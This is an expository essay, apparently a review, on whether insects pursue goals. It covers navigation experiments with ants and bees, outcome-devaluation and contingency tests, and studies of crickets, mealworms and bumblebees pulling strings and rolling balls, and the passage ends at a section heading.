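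Ants learn whole routes as well as single places. *Novel landmark guided routes in ants* reviews experiments in which ants that had been moved to an unfamiliar spot used distant landmarks to reach their goal by a new path. It treats these new paths as a by-product of robust route-following. An ant that can recover from a gust of wind or a stumble on its usual route can recover from a larger displacement in the same way.

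### When the estimate and the landmarks disagree

An experimenter can put two steering rules in conflict and see which one the insect follows. Wehner and colleagues moved a pair of cylinders that marked the nest to various points along the ants' route home. Ants ran past the cylinders when they still had most of the distance to cover, but stopped and searched when their estimate of the remaining distance was nearly zero. If reaching the nest were all that mattered, the ants would have had reason to stop at its landmarks wherever they met them.

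The balance between landmarks and the home vector, the ant's estimate of the distance and direction to the nest, changes during the journey. *Nest-mark orientation versus vector navigation in desert ants* reports earlier findings that landmarks dominate in the last stages of the run, and that ants with farther to go respond to them sooner. This would make sense if a longer journey made the home vector less reliable. *The guidance of desert ants by extended landmarks* also found that the outcome of a conflict between the two depended on how much of the home vector remained.

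In other tests the ants took a direction between the two. Wehner's group used these intermediate directions to work out how much weight each procedure had, and built the weights into a computer model called Navinet. Each module in the model outputs a weighted direction, and the model adds these together. If path integration outputs north with a weight of 0.7 and a landmark memory outputs east with a weight of 0.3, the simulated ant walks 23 degrees east of north. Navinet never computes the ant's position. Dhein quotes Wehner's summary that insects know "where to go, not where they are".

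Webb, a roboticist, tests explanations of this sort by building them into machines. In the 1990s Webb built a wheeled robot with two electronic ears that turned towards whichever side responded first, and it rolled up to a loudspeaker playing a male cricket's song. Webb later worked on the fly larvae that steer towards a smell by changing the size of their swings. Cheng explains that a larva with its brain silenced still crawls and swings from side to side but no longer steers towards the smell. The brain seems to adjust movements that the rest of the nervous system produces, and reversing the adjustment leads the larva away from the smell.

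A robot or simulation that behaves like an insect shows that its rules are sufficient to produce that behavior, but the insect may produce it in another way. Navinet's builders also knew many of the results they wanted it to reproduce, an advantage they would not have had in making a real prediction.

### The case for a map

The neurobiologist Randolf Menzel holds the main rival view, though in 1990 he and Wehner agreed that neither ants nor honeybees had a cognitive map. The psychologist Edward Tolman had introduced that term in 1948 for a representation in a rat's brain of how the places around it relate to one another. An animal with such a map can work out a route between two places it knows, even if it has never travelled directly from one to the other.

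Menzel began to change position around 2000, after an experiment with two groups of bees. One group fed at a fixed feeder, and the other at a feeder that the researchers moved in a circle around the hive every three hours so that the bees could not learn a single route home. The researchers then released bees from both groups in unfamiliar places. Bees from the fixed feeder flew in the direction that would have led home from the feeder. The other bees got home much faster than expected the first time they were displaced. Menzel's team suggested that these bees were using what they had learned of the landscape during their first flights around the hive.

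At that time nobody could follow a bee for long after she took off. By 2005 Menzel's team had fitted bees with small transponders and was tracking them by radar. The researchers caught bees as they were about to leave a feeder and released them elsewhere in an area the bees had explored. According to *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight*, a bee first flew the distance and direction that would have taken her from the feeder to the hive if nobody had moved her. She then searched, and finally flew straight for several hundred metres, either to the hive or to the feeder and then the hive.

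The bee behaved just like a desert ant until the end of the search, so the evidence for a map is her last flight. *Honey bees navigate according to a map-like spatial memory* (2005) stresses that these last flights began all around the hive, far beyond the area where the bees could have steered by matching the view at the hive or feeder. Its two criteria for a map-like memory are that the bee can set a course from any place in her familiar area and that she can choose between at least two goals.

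Navinet reproduced these results too. Bees might store the direction home from each landmark they know, and a lost bee that recognises two landmarks could fly the average of the two directions. She would appear to have a map, but she would remember only a list of views and the direction home from each.

### Shifting the bee's clock

Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues (2014), in *Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map*, tried to rule out steering rules as a full explanation of how bees find their way. Bees tell direction from the sun, which moves across the sky, so they have to allow for the time of day. A stored instruction such as "from this tree, fly north-east" therefore depends on the bee's internal clock, whereas a direction read from a map of the terrain does not.

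The researchers put bees under anaesthetic for six hours, which set their internal clocks back, and released them on flat grassland with no useful skyline. The treated bees first set off, on average, 62 degrees away from the direction untreated bees took, so they were misreading the sun. If they had gone on to use stored directions based on the sun, they should have stayed lost, because a 500-metre flight that is 62 degrees off course ends about 515 metres from its target.

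But the treated bees recovered as well as the untreated ones. Of the 24 treated bees, 19 reached the hive, compared with 11 of 13 untreated bees, and the researchers found no reliable difference in how long or how far the two groups flew to get home. In a second experiment, in which a line of bushes led towards the hive, the treated bees did not set off in the wrong direction. That is unlike the ants that ran straight past the cylinders marking their nest.

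The samples are large enough to make it unlikely that the clock shift ruined the bees' homing, but they can't rule out a moderate effect. By the researchers' own calculation, the return figures support "no effect" only slightly more than a drop of up to 20 percentage points. Still, if the bees had relied on directions based on the sun, the drop should have been much larger than that.

The title's claim of proof is disputed. In a reply that Dhein summarises, Cheung and colleagues argued that the results could still be explained without a map, and that the anaesthetic might not have affected the bees as the researchers assumed. A bee might, for instance, turn until the ground ahead looked as it had on earlier flights home, which would not require a clock. Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues (2014), in *Reply to Cheung et al*, maintained that a map was the best explanation, and dismissed the alternative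 because it rested on data from walking insects. Fred Dyer had repeated an earlier experiment in support of bee maps and disagreed with its interpretation. In Scientific American's *Bees Build Mental Maps to Get Home*, he accepted that the study ruled out bees adding sun-based directions, but not that it established a map.

### Directions from another bee

A returning honeybee uses the waggle dance to tell her nestmates the distance and direction of food from the hive. In *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers* (2023), Wang, Chen and colleagues asked whether a bee that follows a dance learns only a course to fly or also the place it leads to.

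Suppose that the dance indicates food 400 metres east of the hive, and that researchers release the recruited bee 300 metres north of the hive. If she has learned only a course, she will fly 400 metres east and end up 300 metres north of the food. To reach it, she would also have to fly 300 metres south. According to the university's account, published by idw, bees can fly to the place a dance indicates from starting points other than the hive.

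The ants made the same calculation when they came out of the tunnel in the wrong place, subtracting their own position from the target's. They had walked through the tunnel, so they could get their own position from the running estimate. A bee carried in a dark box has no such estimate and must get her position from the landscape. She has also never been to the target. This result is the hardest to explain with a theory that allows only practised routes and views of places the insect has visited.

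This is less of a problem for a theory in which insects store several vectors (distances with directions) and add them together. The bee could recognise a landmark, recall the way home from it and add the course given by the dance, without relating all the places she knows to one another. Wehner and colleagues called this a "vector map" in 1996 and saw no evidence for it in ants or bees. Patel, Roberts and colleagues have since found some, which they report in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee* (2024). In their experiments, walking bumblebees kept several vectors in long-term memory and recalled them at a familiar place to get home. They regard this as a plausible basis for flexible navigation with far fewer neurons than a vertebrate has. If the vectors depend on the sun, though, the clock-shift results still need explaining.

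### What the two camps disagree about

Dhein argues that the two sides disagree about how insects use information about the world. On Dhein's reading, both believe that insects carry such information in their brains, and they largely agree on what would count as a map, although other writers had attributed the dispute to confusion over that word. In Menzel's account, a bee combines what she knows, works out where she is and then chooses where to go. In *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* (2023), Menzel describes the bee's memory as a network of places connected to compass directions, and argues that a bee following a dance expects the landscape features she will meet on the way. In Wehner's account, the separate procedures interact only after each has produced a direction.

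A map holds the same information whether an insect is hungry or heading home, so the insect can use all of it for any goal. In Navinet, the insect's motivational state switches some memories on and others off. *Ant Navigation* supports this arrangement in an Australian desert ant, *Melophorus bagoti*, which learns one route out to food and a different one back. Homing ants that came upon their own outbound route behaved as though they were lost, although they had walked it many times. An ant with a map should have recognised where it was and turned for home.

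Dhein traces the remaining disagreement to the researchers' training and their animals. Wehner's approach comes from a German-speaking tradition that explained complex behaviour by instinct, while Menzel also drew on American psychologists who studied learning. Desert ants walk over flat, often empty ground, and bees fly for kilometres over varied terrain, so each camp can argue that the other's insect is unsuitable for answering the question. Menzel also doubts that behaviour alone can settle the disagreement, and looks for evidence in how nerve cells work.

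Whether insects use a map matters less for identifying a goal than the dispute suggests, because both camps accept that an insect can remember a target and reach it by a path it has never taken. Neither a reflex chain nor a habit of practised movements can do this. Jumping spiders, which reach prey by detours, may do the same. But a target can guide an insect without the insect evaluating what it will find there. Andel and Wehner's ants had repeatedly reached the nest, and their position estimate still led them away from it.

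There are hints that bees weigh their targets. In Menzel's radar studies some bees went to the feeder before going home, and *Navigation outside of the box* reports that bees' willingness to take a shortcut between feeding places depends on the effort involved. But a rule that gives less weight to distant targets could have the same effect. In all these experiments the researchers changed where the insect was, how it measured distance or how it read the sun. They did not make the food worthless to see whether the insect still set out for it.

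## The view that a goal is an outcome the animal values

Before calling the nest or the feeder a goal, psychologists of learning want to know whether an insect would still go there if it no longer wanted what was there. Its ability to find the way is not enough.

In 1990, Heyes and Dickinson set out two criteria for a goal-directed action. The animal must believe that its action causes the outcome, and it must currently desire that outcome. Someone who wants coffee and believes that the machine down the corridor makes it will walk there, but will stay put if they lose either the desire or the belief. *Actions and Habits* (2018), a later account of the theory, calls these requirements the belief criterion and the desire criterion, and calls the step from belief and desire to action practical inference.

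An experimenter can test for desire by making the outcome unattractive, and for belief by arranging for the action to stop producing it. A goal-directed action should decline in both cases. Heyes and Dickinson wanted tests that a behaviour could fail, because people readily see wants and beliefs almost anywhere, even in a sunflower turning towards the light. They applied the same standard to the bee's cognitive map, arguing that unless the map can guide behaviour that makes sense given what is on it, nobody can tell whether it means anything to the bee.

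Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that no experiment can test a single belief in isolation, because a defender can always blame a failure on another assumption. Heyes and Dickinson agreed that no single result is decisive. They offered the criteria as a practical guide for deciding when to give up an explanation.

### Making the reward unwanted

*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the model experiment, which Adams and Dickinson carried out in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The researchers then let one group eat pellets and made those rats ill with an injection of lithium chloride. In a second group, the illness came at a different time from the pellets, so the rats had no reason to connect the two. After several rounds, the first group ate fewer pellets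 than the second. All the rats then went back to the lever, which no longer delivered pellets, and the first group pressed it less than the second.

This procedure is called outcome devaluation, and it depends on the rats falling ill away from the lever, so that pressing never leads to anything bad. If they had pressed, eaten and then felt sick, the sickness could have put them off pressing directly, as a burn puts a child off touching a stove.

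The last stage was an extinction test, in which pressing no longer brought pellets. If pellets had still come, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing now brought something nasty. Without pellets, a rat could know this only by combining two facts it had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are no longer good to eat. The comparison group was needed because any rat presses less once the pellets stop.

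In a passage quoted in the lecture slides *minor action puzzle*, Dickinson recalled that some lever pressing continued after devaluation, and that he and his colleagues suspected this "residual responding" was habit. Longer training produces more of this responding. Smith and Graybiel (2014), in *Investigating habits*, explain that rats trained long after they have mastered the task keep working for food that now disgusts them. Habits also form sooner if food becomes available only after varying intervals, which weakens the link between each press and each reward. The test therefore classifies a behaviour only at one stage of training, because the same lever press can be a goal-directed action one week and a habit a few weeks later.

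A rat may also have to discover that it no longer likes its reward. After Balleine and Dickinson paired sugar with illness just once, rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar again before the test. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found something similar with hunger in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*. Making hungry rats less hungry had no detectable effect on their pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets when less hungry.

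This need for a second taste doesn't apply to everything a rat does for food. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, and rewarded them with sugar water in one session. Eight rats got a lithium injection straight afterwards, and the other eight got it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In an extinction test the next day, the rats injected straight away did less of the second action but no less of the first. In another experiment, the first action declined only in rats that had tasted the sugar again before the test.

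Balleine and colleagues think that an action close to the reward is partly under Pavlovian influence. The expectation of food draws the animal toward it, and this pull weakens as soon as the food loses its appeal. An action further from the reward depends more on what the animal has learned about the outcome. Insect experiments usually measure an approach to food or to a signal for food, the behaviour most likely to pass a devaluation test for Pavlovian reasons.

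### Breaking the link between action and reward

Devaluation changes how much the animal wants the reward, but not how the reward depends on the animal's action. Contingency degradation changes this dependence while the reward keeps its value. The experimenter gives the reward whether or not the animal acts, or even gives more of it when the animal does nothing.

The strength of the connection between an action and a reward is the chance of a reward after the action minus the chance of a reward without it. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used this measure in a computer task where people pressed keys for coins. During training, a press in any second had a 60 per cent chance of bringing coins, and doing nothing never brought any, so the difference was 0.6. In the test, a press still had a 60 per cent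 chance, but doing nothing had a 90 per cent chance, so the difference was −0.3.

A person who pressed once a second for two minutes would expect 72 rewards in both training and the test, while a person who never pressed would expect none in training and 108 in the test. Each press is rewarded as often as before, so a habit that grew because rewards followed presses should not weaken. Only somebody who compares pressing with not pressing can learn to stop. Molinero and colleagues point out that the test works only if the chance of a reward with a press, minus the chance without one, falls below zero. If that difference only drops from 0.6 to 0.3 and pressing has no drawback, a person who wants coins should keep pressing.

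The pigeon whose pecks cancelled its food faced an extreme version of this test. Allen and Bekoff suggested that an animal in that position might reasonably keep believing that approaching brings food, if it still gets some. Chicks in one such experiment kept approaching a food bowl and succeeded about 30 per cent of the time. Heyes and Dickinson replied that this could not explain why the pigeon resumed pecking once the food came back. A bird that believed pecking brought food should have become less sure of this each time food arrived without a peck.

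The devaluation and contingency degradation tests can give different results. Molinero and colleagues report that rats with damage to parts of the hippocampal system still respond to devaluation but no longer adjust to a degraded contingency. According to Smith and Graybiel, Pavlovian responses usually weaken when the reward loses its value but tend not to depend on whether the response has any effect. For example, a dog that drools at a bell will drool less after a large meal, although drooling never brought it any food.

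| | The reward loses its value | The action stops bringing the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed action | Declines | Declines once the animal has noticed |
| Pavlovian response | Usually declines | Continues while the signal still predicts the reward |
| Habit | Continues | Continues, or fades slowly |

An animal that passes the devaluation test could therefore belong in either of the first two rows. To place it in the first row, an experimenter needs to show that the animal learned the effect of its own action.

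### Crickets that had drunk their fill

Crickets at first respond according to the value of a reward, but they can come to ignore that value after three days of training. In *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets*, Mizunami (2021) reviews the experiments that showed this, which Mizunami's team published in 2019. The researchers kept crickets without water for three days. They then held scented paper near each cricket's antennae for three seconds and touched a drop of water to its mouth. Some crickets had four trials on one day, and others had four a day for three days.

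Before the test, the researchers let the crickets drink until they stopped. They then put each cricket in an arena with two scent sources under gauze, one with the trained odour and one with another, and measured how long it explored each. Crickets with one day of training no longer preferred the trained odour, but those with three days of training still did, as thirsty crickets would. Control experiments showed that drinking had not simply made the crickets less able or less inclined to explore.

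The crickets' response stopped depending on thirst only after training spread over several days. The number of trials alone did not explain the change, because drinking still reduced the response at least in part when the team gave all twelve trials in one day or six on each of two days.

The team also gave crickets a drug that blocks octopamine, a chemical messenger that many researchers regard as the insect counterpart of noradrenaline. The drug abolished the response to the odour after one day of training but had no effect after three. It reduced or abolished the response in crickets given twelve trials in one day or six on each of two days. The drug and the drink therefore affected the response after the same training schedules, which makes it less likely that the crickets that kept responding after the drink had merely failed to drink enough.

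Mizunami's model has two routes from the odour to the response. One runs directly from neurons that register the odour to neurons that produce the response. The other passes through octopamine neurons that signal the value of water. Early in training, the cricket responds only if both routes are active, so it does not respond when it has drunk its fill and its octopamine neurons are inactive. After three days of training, the direct route is strong enough to work alone. Mizunami cautions that the model is conceptual and that researchers still have to look for it in the cricket's brain.

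These results are evidence about desire but not about belief. The experimenter brought water to the crickets' mouths whatever they did, so they had no action of their own to form a belief about. They learned that an odour predicts water, which is Pavlovian learning. The odour seems to trigger the early response by calling up a memory of water, and the later response directly.

Mizunami calls the later response a habit, by analogy with the rats that went on pressing. The habits of rats and people usually weaken outside the place where they formed, but crickets trained for three days in the light responded equally in the dark. Crickets trained for only one day responded less in the dark. Mizunami also knows of no other animal in which longer training makes a Pavlovian response stop depending on the value of the reward. The cricket's habit may therefore have little in common with the rat's,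 even though the same test identifies both.

The crickets also seem to have adjusted more readily than the hungry rats, which pressed less only after eating the pellets in their new state. That may be because the crickets' response was Pavlovian. But the crickets had drunk their fill of the reward itself, so they could have learned from the last few drops that water was no longer worth having.

Fruit flies show something similar. Mizunami describes experiments in which flies that had already had enough sugar or water responded less to an odour associated with it. In other experiments, researchers used light to switch on certain dopamine neurons, which triggered the learned response in hungry or thirsty flies but not in sated ones.

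### Honeybees and bitter sugar

Lai, Despouy and colleagues (2020), in *Degradation of an appetitive olfactory memory via devaluation of sugar reward*, made the reward itself unpleasant. They fixed honeybees in small tubes so that the bees could move only their antennae and mouthparts, and gave them four trials of an odour followed by fructose solution. A hungry bee sticks out her tongue when sugar touches her antennae, and by the fourth trial 83 per cent of the 249 bees did so in response to the odour alone. The researchers kept the 204 that had responded on that trial.

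Forty minutes later, the researchers touched the antennae of 41 bees with fructose and then gave them a drink of quinine, which makes bees ill and kills some of them. They did this four times. Another 36 bees received fructose and quinine in separate trials. Two more groups received water in place of quinine, and a fifth group received no treatment.

The researchers tested the bees the next day. In an earlier experiment, bees tested 90 minutes after the quinine had lost interest in the odour whether or not the quinine had followed the fructose, probably just because they felt ill. Waiting a day allowed the survivors to recover, so a difference between the first two groups would show what they had learned.

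| Treatment | Bees | Responded to fructose | Responded to the trained odour but not to a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fructose followed by quinine | 41 | 56% | 27% |
| The three other treated groups | 36 to 42 each | 74% to 83% | 52% to 56% |
| No treatment | 46 | 91% | 65% |

The bees had never experienced the odour together with quinine, so their memory of the odour must have changed in value along with the fructose. In a further experiment with 30 bees per group, a high dose of a serotonin blocker after the quinine preserved the odour memory, but a dopamine blocker did not. The effect is clearest in the table's last column. The researchers found no reliable difference between the groups when they averaged how often the bees responded to the two odours.

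Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (*Goal-directed behavior in Tenebrio molitor larvae*, 2024) point to another problem with treating this as evidence of a goal. The fructose made the bees stick out their tongues, and the quinine came next, so the bees were performing the same response that the researchers later tested, but the rats had not pressed the lever while they were learning to dislike the pellets. Like the crickets, the bees had learned what an odour predicted, and they had never needed to stick out their tongues to get the odour or the fructose.

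### Mealworms in a maze

Dissegna and colleagues wanted an insect test in which the animal's own choice brought the reward. They kept mealworms, the larvae of a beetle, without food for two days, then put them in a small plastic Y-maze with two identical arms, each 3 centimetres long. A larva got 30 seconds with a slice of apple if it reached the end of one arm and nothing if it reached the end of the other. The apple was on the left for some larvae and on the right for others.

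In each session of 15 training trials, the researchers closed one arm on each trial, leaving the apple side open ten times and the empty side five times. Five free-choice trials followed. By the end of the first day, all 27 larvae chose the apple side in at least four of five free trials, and 20 of them did so again the next day. The researchers divided those 20 into two groups of ten.

Away from the maze, the researchers let the experimental larvae eat apple for 30 seconds, then put a drop of lemon on their mouths. They repeated this until a larva retreated into its paper holder for three minutes, which usually took two rounds. The control larvae got the same treatment with wheat bran instead of apple. Both groups then had five unrewarded trials in the maze.

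On the first of these trials, all the control larvae but none of the experimental larvae visited the arm that used to lead to apple. Over the five trials, visits to that arm averaged 14.5 per cent in the experimental group and 58 per cent in the control group. The control larvae gradually stopped going there, as expected when no apple came.

The study had only ten larvae in each group, but chance is a poor explanation for the result of that first trial. If the lemon treatment had made no difference and ten of the 20 larvae were going to visit the arm anyway, the probability that all ten would be in the control group is 1 in 184,756. The small sample is more of a problem for estimating the size of the effect in other mealworms, especially since the researchers tested only the larvae that had remembered their training best. The lemon alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had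 it. In a pilot experiment, larvae that had lost their appetite for one food still approached another.

It is less clear what the experimental larvae were doing. The researchers scored a trial zero if the larva entered the other arm or failed to reach the end of either arm within five minutes. If the larvae had merely lost interest in apple and still wandered the maze, they should have entered each arm about half the time, and the probability that all ten would miss the apple arm is about 1 in 1,000. They must have been avoiding it or not finishing the trial, and separate counts of these two outcomes would show which.

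Dissegna and colleagues argue that the larva's choice of arm was an instrumental action, equivalent to a rat's lever press. The two arms looked the same, so neither could become a visual signal for food. The apple was out of sight, and the larva got it only after reaching the end of the arm, so the food could not have drawn it along. They therefore attribute the result to the larva's own choice to turn left or right.

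But to learn which arm to enter, the larvae must have had some way of telling the arms apart. They might have used the feeling of turning left, or a difference in light or smell that the researchers had not noticed. Any of these cues could have become a Pavlovian signal for apple. If a trace of apple had remained in the arm, larvae that now disliked apple could have avoided the smell without remembering what the arm led to. Using a fresh maze for the test would rule this out. The arms were also only 3 centimetres long, so entering one was an action close to food, and Balleine and colleagues found a Pavlovian influence on such actions in rats.

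Dissegna and colleagues also argue that if the larvae's approach was Pavlovian, the result would be "even more remarkable", because it would put unlearned responses under goal-directed control. This doesn't follow from the two criteria. A sated cricket also stops approaching an odour, and we can explain that without supposing it believes its approach causes water. The second test exists because an animal can meet the desire criterion without meeting the belief criterion.

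Nobody gave the mealworms a contingency test. A researcher could provide apple in the starting chamber whenever a larva stayed out of the trained arm, and withhold it whenever the larva went in. A larva that entered the arm to get apple should learn to stay out, while one that entered because the arm had become a signal for apple might behave like the pigeon and go in again each time the apple returned.

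Using two foods, with apple in the left arm and bran in the right, would also help. Robert Rescorla trained rats this way, rewarding one action with pellets and another with sugar water, and then spoiled one of the rewards. The larvae should move to the bran side if the researchers put lemon with the apple, and to the apple side if they put it with the bran. A larva that was ill or unwilling to move would do neither. This design would show that the larvae remember which food is where, but the researchers would still need the contingency test to show that larvae know what their own choice does.

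### Weighing heat against sugar

Devaluation removes an outcome's value altogether, whereas Matilda Gibbons and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, tested whether bees could weigh a good outcome against a bad one. They offered bumblebees feeders marked with different colours and containing different concentrations of sugar. Some of the feeders with the most sugar stood on pads heated to 55 °C, hot enough to harm the bees.

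The bees avoided the hot feeders when the unheated ones also held a strong sugar solution, but they fed more from the hot feeders as the sugar in the unheated ones became weaker. A fixed reflex to withdraw from heat would have kept them away regardless of what the other feeders held. The bees also used colours they had learned, so the trade-off could not have taken place only in the sense organs that detect heat and sugar.

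In a simple model of this trade-off, a feeder's value is its percentage of sugar, and heat subtracts 15 points. A hot feeder with 40 per cent sugar is then worth 25. The bee should prefer it to a cool feeder with 10 or 20 per cent, but not to one with 30 or 40. Real bees' preferences shifted gradually, as they would if the values they assigned varied a little from visit to visit.

The heated-feeder experiment goes further than the cricket and honeybee experiments by showing one motive gradually giving way to another. But it is weaker evidence that the bees predict what they will find, because they could have learned directly how good each colour of feeder had been, heat included, and chosen the best. A model-free learner would do this by storing how good each option has been, without predicting the outcome. To test for prediction, a researcher could spoil the sugar for the bees away from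 the feeders after they had learned the colours, then see whether they still put up with the heat.

### People who failed to form habits

The case for using devaluation to test for goals rests partly on its ability to detect habits, and rats do become less sensitive to devaluation with practice. Habits have been much harder to produce in people. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) reported that after volunteers had eaten their fill of a snack, those who had practised pressing keys for snacks over three days reduced their pressing for it less than those who had practised for one day. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes five failed attempts to produce the same effect of practice, including two with Tricomi's task.

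In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to prevent mild electric shocks to their wrists. Some had two practice trials with each warning signal and others had 33. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. The students cut their responses to that wrist's signal by 74 per cent and to the other by 2 per cent, and the extra practice made no reliable difference. In one of the snack experiments, the group trained for three days averaged 11,407 presses and the group trained for one day averaged 2,105. Both groups reduced their pressing equally for the snack they had just filled up on.

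De Wit and colleagues suggest several reasons. Rats that can choose between two responses may stay goal-directed even after long training, and most of the human tasks offered a choice. Three days may also be too short, since new habits took an average of 66 days to form in a study of people's daily lives. Or the volunteers may have formed habits and easily overridden them.

The last possibility reveals a weakness in the test, which treats habit and goal-directed control as opposites. An animal that keeps working for a spoiled reward may have a strong habit, or it may have an ordinary habit and weak goal-directed control. The octopamine experiments help with this problem in crickets because they provide a second measure that doesn't depend on making the reward less attractive, but most insect experiments have no such measure.

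Contingency degradation has not done better. Molinero and colleagues trained people for three days, with 24 two-minute blocks of practice for one key and six for another, and then made pressing counterproductive. In three runs of the experiment, with 50, 57 and 147 participants, they found no reliable sign that the extra practice made people more persistent. In the largest, people were pressing each key in 91 per cent of the available seconds by the end of training. In the test, this fell to 40 per cent for the well-practised key and 38 per cent for the other.

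Some participants kept pressing, and they tended to be the ones who still thought that pressing brought coins. Although their pressing looked habitual, they were acting sensibly on a mistaken belief, which is goal-directed by Heyes and Dickinson's definition. Habits may also be easy to suppress when people only have to refrain from pressing. Other experiments have found signs of habits when people had to choose between responses within about half a second.

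Molinero and colleagues could discover the mistaken belief by asking their participants. With an insect, the test itself has to show whether the animal has learned about the change. In the contingency test proposed for mealworms, a larva that had learned that apple now comes to the starting chamber should go to the spot where it arrives. If the larva did so and still went down the trained arm, its persistence would be evidence against a goal. If it never went to that spot, it might not have noticed the change.

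## The view that new solutions reveal a goal

A rat at a lever and a mealworm in a maze repeat what a researcher trained them to do, so they may be acting out of habit. Some researchers prefer to test whether an animal can reach a familiar outcome when it has no practised way of doing so. If the problem is new to both the species and the individual, the animal can't be relying on an evolved routine or a habit. If it still finds a way, these researchers argue, the outcome must be guiding its behaviour.

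The model for such tests is more than a century old. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler hung a banana out of reach of a group of chimpanzees and left boxes and sticks nearby. The chimpanzees tried and failed to grab the banana, then stacked the boxes and climbed up to it (Prisco, 2026, *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment*). Psychologists call this insight, meaning that the animal understands the problem without trial and error or copying others.

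Insight is hard to establish because an animal can solve a new problem without understanding how an action or object brings about a result (means-end understanding). It may succeed by luck, recognise something that looks like an earlier sign of food, or respond to visible progress, known as perceptual feedback. For example, an animal pulling in food on a string sees the food come nearer with every tug, and that may be enough to keep it tugging.

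### Pulling strings

Alem and colleagues (2016), in *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling in an Insect*, taught bumblebees to drag an artificial flower out from under a transparent table. At first, the table covered only half of the flower, a blue disc. When it covered three-quarters, the bees slid the disc out by working their legs back and forth while pushing their heads against the table's edge. By the end of training, they were pulling the flower out by a string. Other bees learned to pull the string by watching trained ones. Most bees with no training failed, though a few solved the task alone.

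A bee could learn all this without knowing what a string does. To test for such knowledge, Wen, Lu and colleagues (2024) offered bees two flowers under a transparent table, one attached to its string and the other separated from its string by a gap (*Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings … indicate means-end comprehension?*). They glued both strings to the floor so that pulling moved neither and the bees could not learn from the result. They ran nine versions with different bees. The table shows how many bees in each version went first to the connected string.

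| What the bees saw in training | Strings in the test | Chose the connected string first |
|---|---|---|
| A flower with no string | Straight | 10 of 21 |
| A white string attached to the flower | Straight | 13 of 18 |
| The same | Straight, with the loose string pointing at its flower | 17 of 18 |
| A green string | Straight, white | 7 of 10 |
| A blue string | Straight, white | 14 of 16 |
| Tape over the table, hiding the string | Straight | 10 of 15 |
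| The same, with a second table hiding the string behind the bee | Straight | 5 of 10 |
| A white string attached to the flower | Connected string coiled | 11 of 20 |
| The same | Both strings coiled | 10 of 19 |

The bees in the top row knew that the flower held sugar and had fetched it from under the table, but they had never pulled a string, and they chose at random. Bees trained with a string preferred the connected one, even in an unfamiliar colour. These results alone would suggest that bees learn from experience how strings work.

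Tests with coiled strings suggest that the bees did not understand why strings matter. A coiled string still connects to the flower, so a bee that understood this should have gone on choosing it. Of 36 bees trained and tested with straight white strings, 30 chose correctly the first time, but when one or both strings were coiled, only 21 of 39 did. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bees had memorised the lollipop-like image of a flower on a straight string and looked for it in the test.

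A reviewer suggested the most useful control. In an earlier version of the study by Wen and colleagues, bees trained with tape over the table still came to prefer connected strings, and the researchers credited the bees' memory of the lollipop. The reviewer objected, in the published reviews, that these bees could not see the lollipop while they were pulling, so they would have had to turn round afterwards and memorise it. The reviewer proposed a screen behind the bee. When Wen and colleagues hid the string behind the bee as well, the bees' first choices fell to chance. Over the whole test, these ten bees chose the connected string less often than expected by chance, which image matching doesn't explain.

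A bee that understood strings might still fail the test with coiled strings, because insects see much less detail than people do and the bee might not see whether a coil has a gap in it. This is another capability confound, so the result does not quite rule out means-end understanding, although one reviewer thought it did. But image matching explains more of the table, because bees that were matching images would fail if they had seen only straight strings or had never seen the lollipop.

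Vertebrates often do no better. Untrained dogs and cats fail when they have to choose between connected and broken strings. New Caledonian crows, which make tools in the wild, show no preference for the connected string if they cannot see the food moving toward them.

A bee can have a goal without understanding how strings work. Heyes and Dickinson's belief criterion does not require an animal to know how its action brings about the outcome. People press lift buttons to reach the fourth floor without knowing anything about cables. A trained bee could likewise pull a string because she expects sugar, even if she can't tell a useful string from a useless one. One of Wen and colleagues' reviewers doubted that she even knows she is pulling a string. Bees scrabble at flowers with their legs when they forage, and she may have learned only that scrabbling here brings sugar. Wen and colleagues replied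 that solving a Rubik's cube also uses finger movements that evolved for opening nuts, and that the thinking behind the movements is what matters.

### Choosing a nearer ball

In 2017, Olli Loukola, Lars Chittka and their colleagues gave bees a task further from anything they do at flowers, which was to roll a ball to the centre of a platform for sugar water. According to Live Science's *Goal! Ball-Rolling Bees Score Big Science Wins*, Loukola wanted a task that bees had probably never encountered in the history of the species. The researchers first showed some bees the task by moving the ball with a plastic bee on a transparent rod.

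The researchers then tested what bees learn from watching a demonstration. The Los Angeles Times (2017) describes an arena with three yellow balls, where the researchers had glued down the two nearest the centre. A trained bee could therefore move only the farthest ball, and some other bees watched her do it. When the observers had their turn with loose balls, they tended to roll a nearer one.

If the observing bee had copied the movement or learned which ball went with sugar, she should have chosen the farthest ball. She used a closer one instead and got the same result with less work. In Queen Mary University of London's *Ball-rolling bees reveal complex learning*, Chittka called the study the last nail in the coffin of the idea that small brains allow only simple learning.

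A simpler account is that the observer learned that sugar appears when a ball is at the centre, and went there. She would meet the balls nearest the centre first, so she could save effort without comparing routes. The researchers could separate the two accounts by putting the nearest ball behind an obstacle, so that rolling a more distant one would be quicker. Bees also don't need a demonstration to roll balls, as some in the earlier experiments did it without seeing one (Bridges and colleagues, 2024, *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*).

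### The ball as a step

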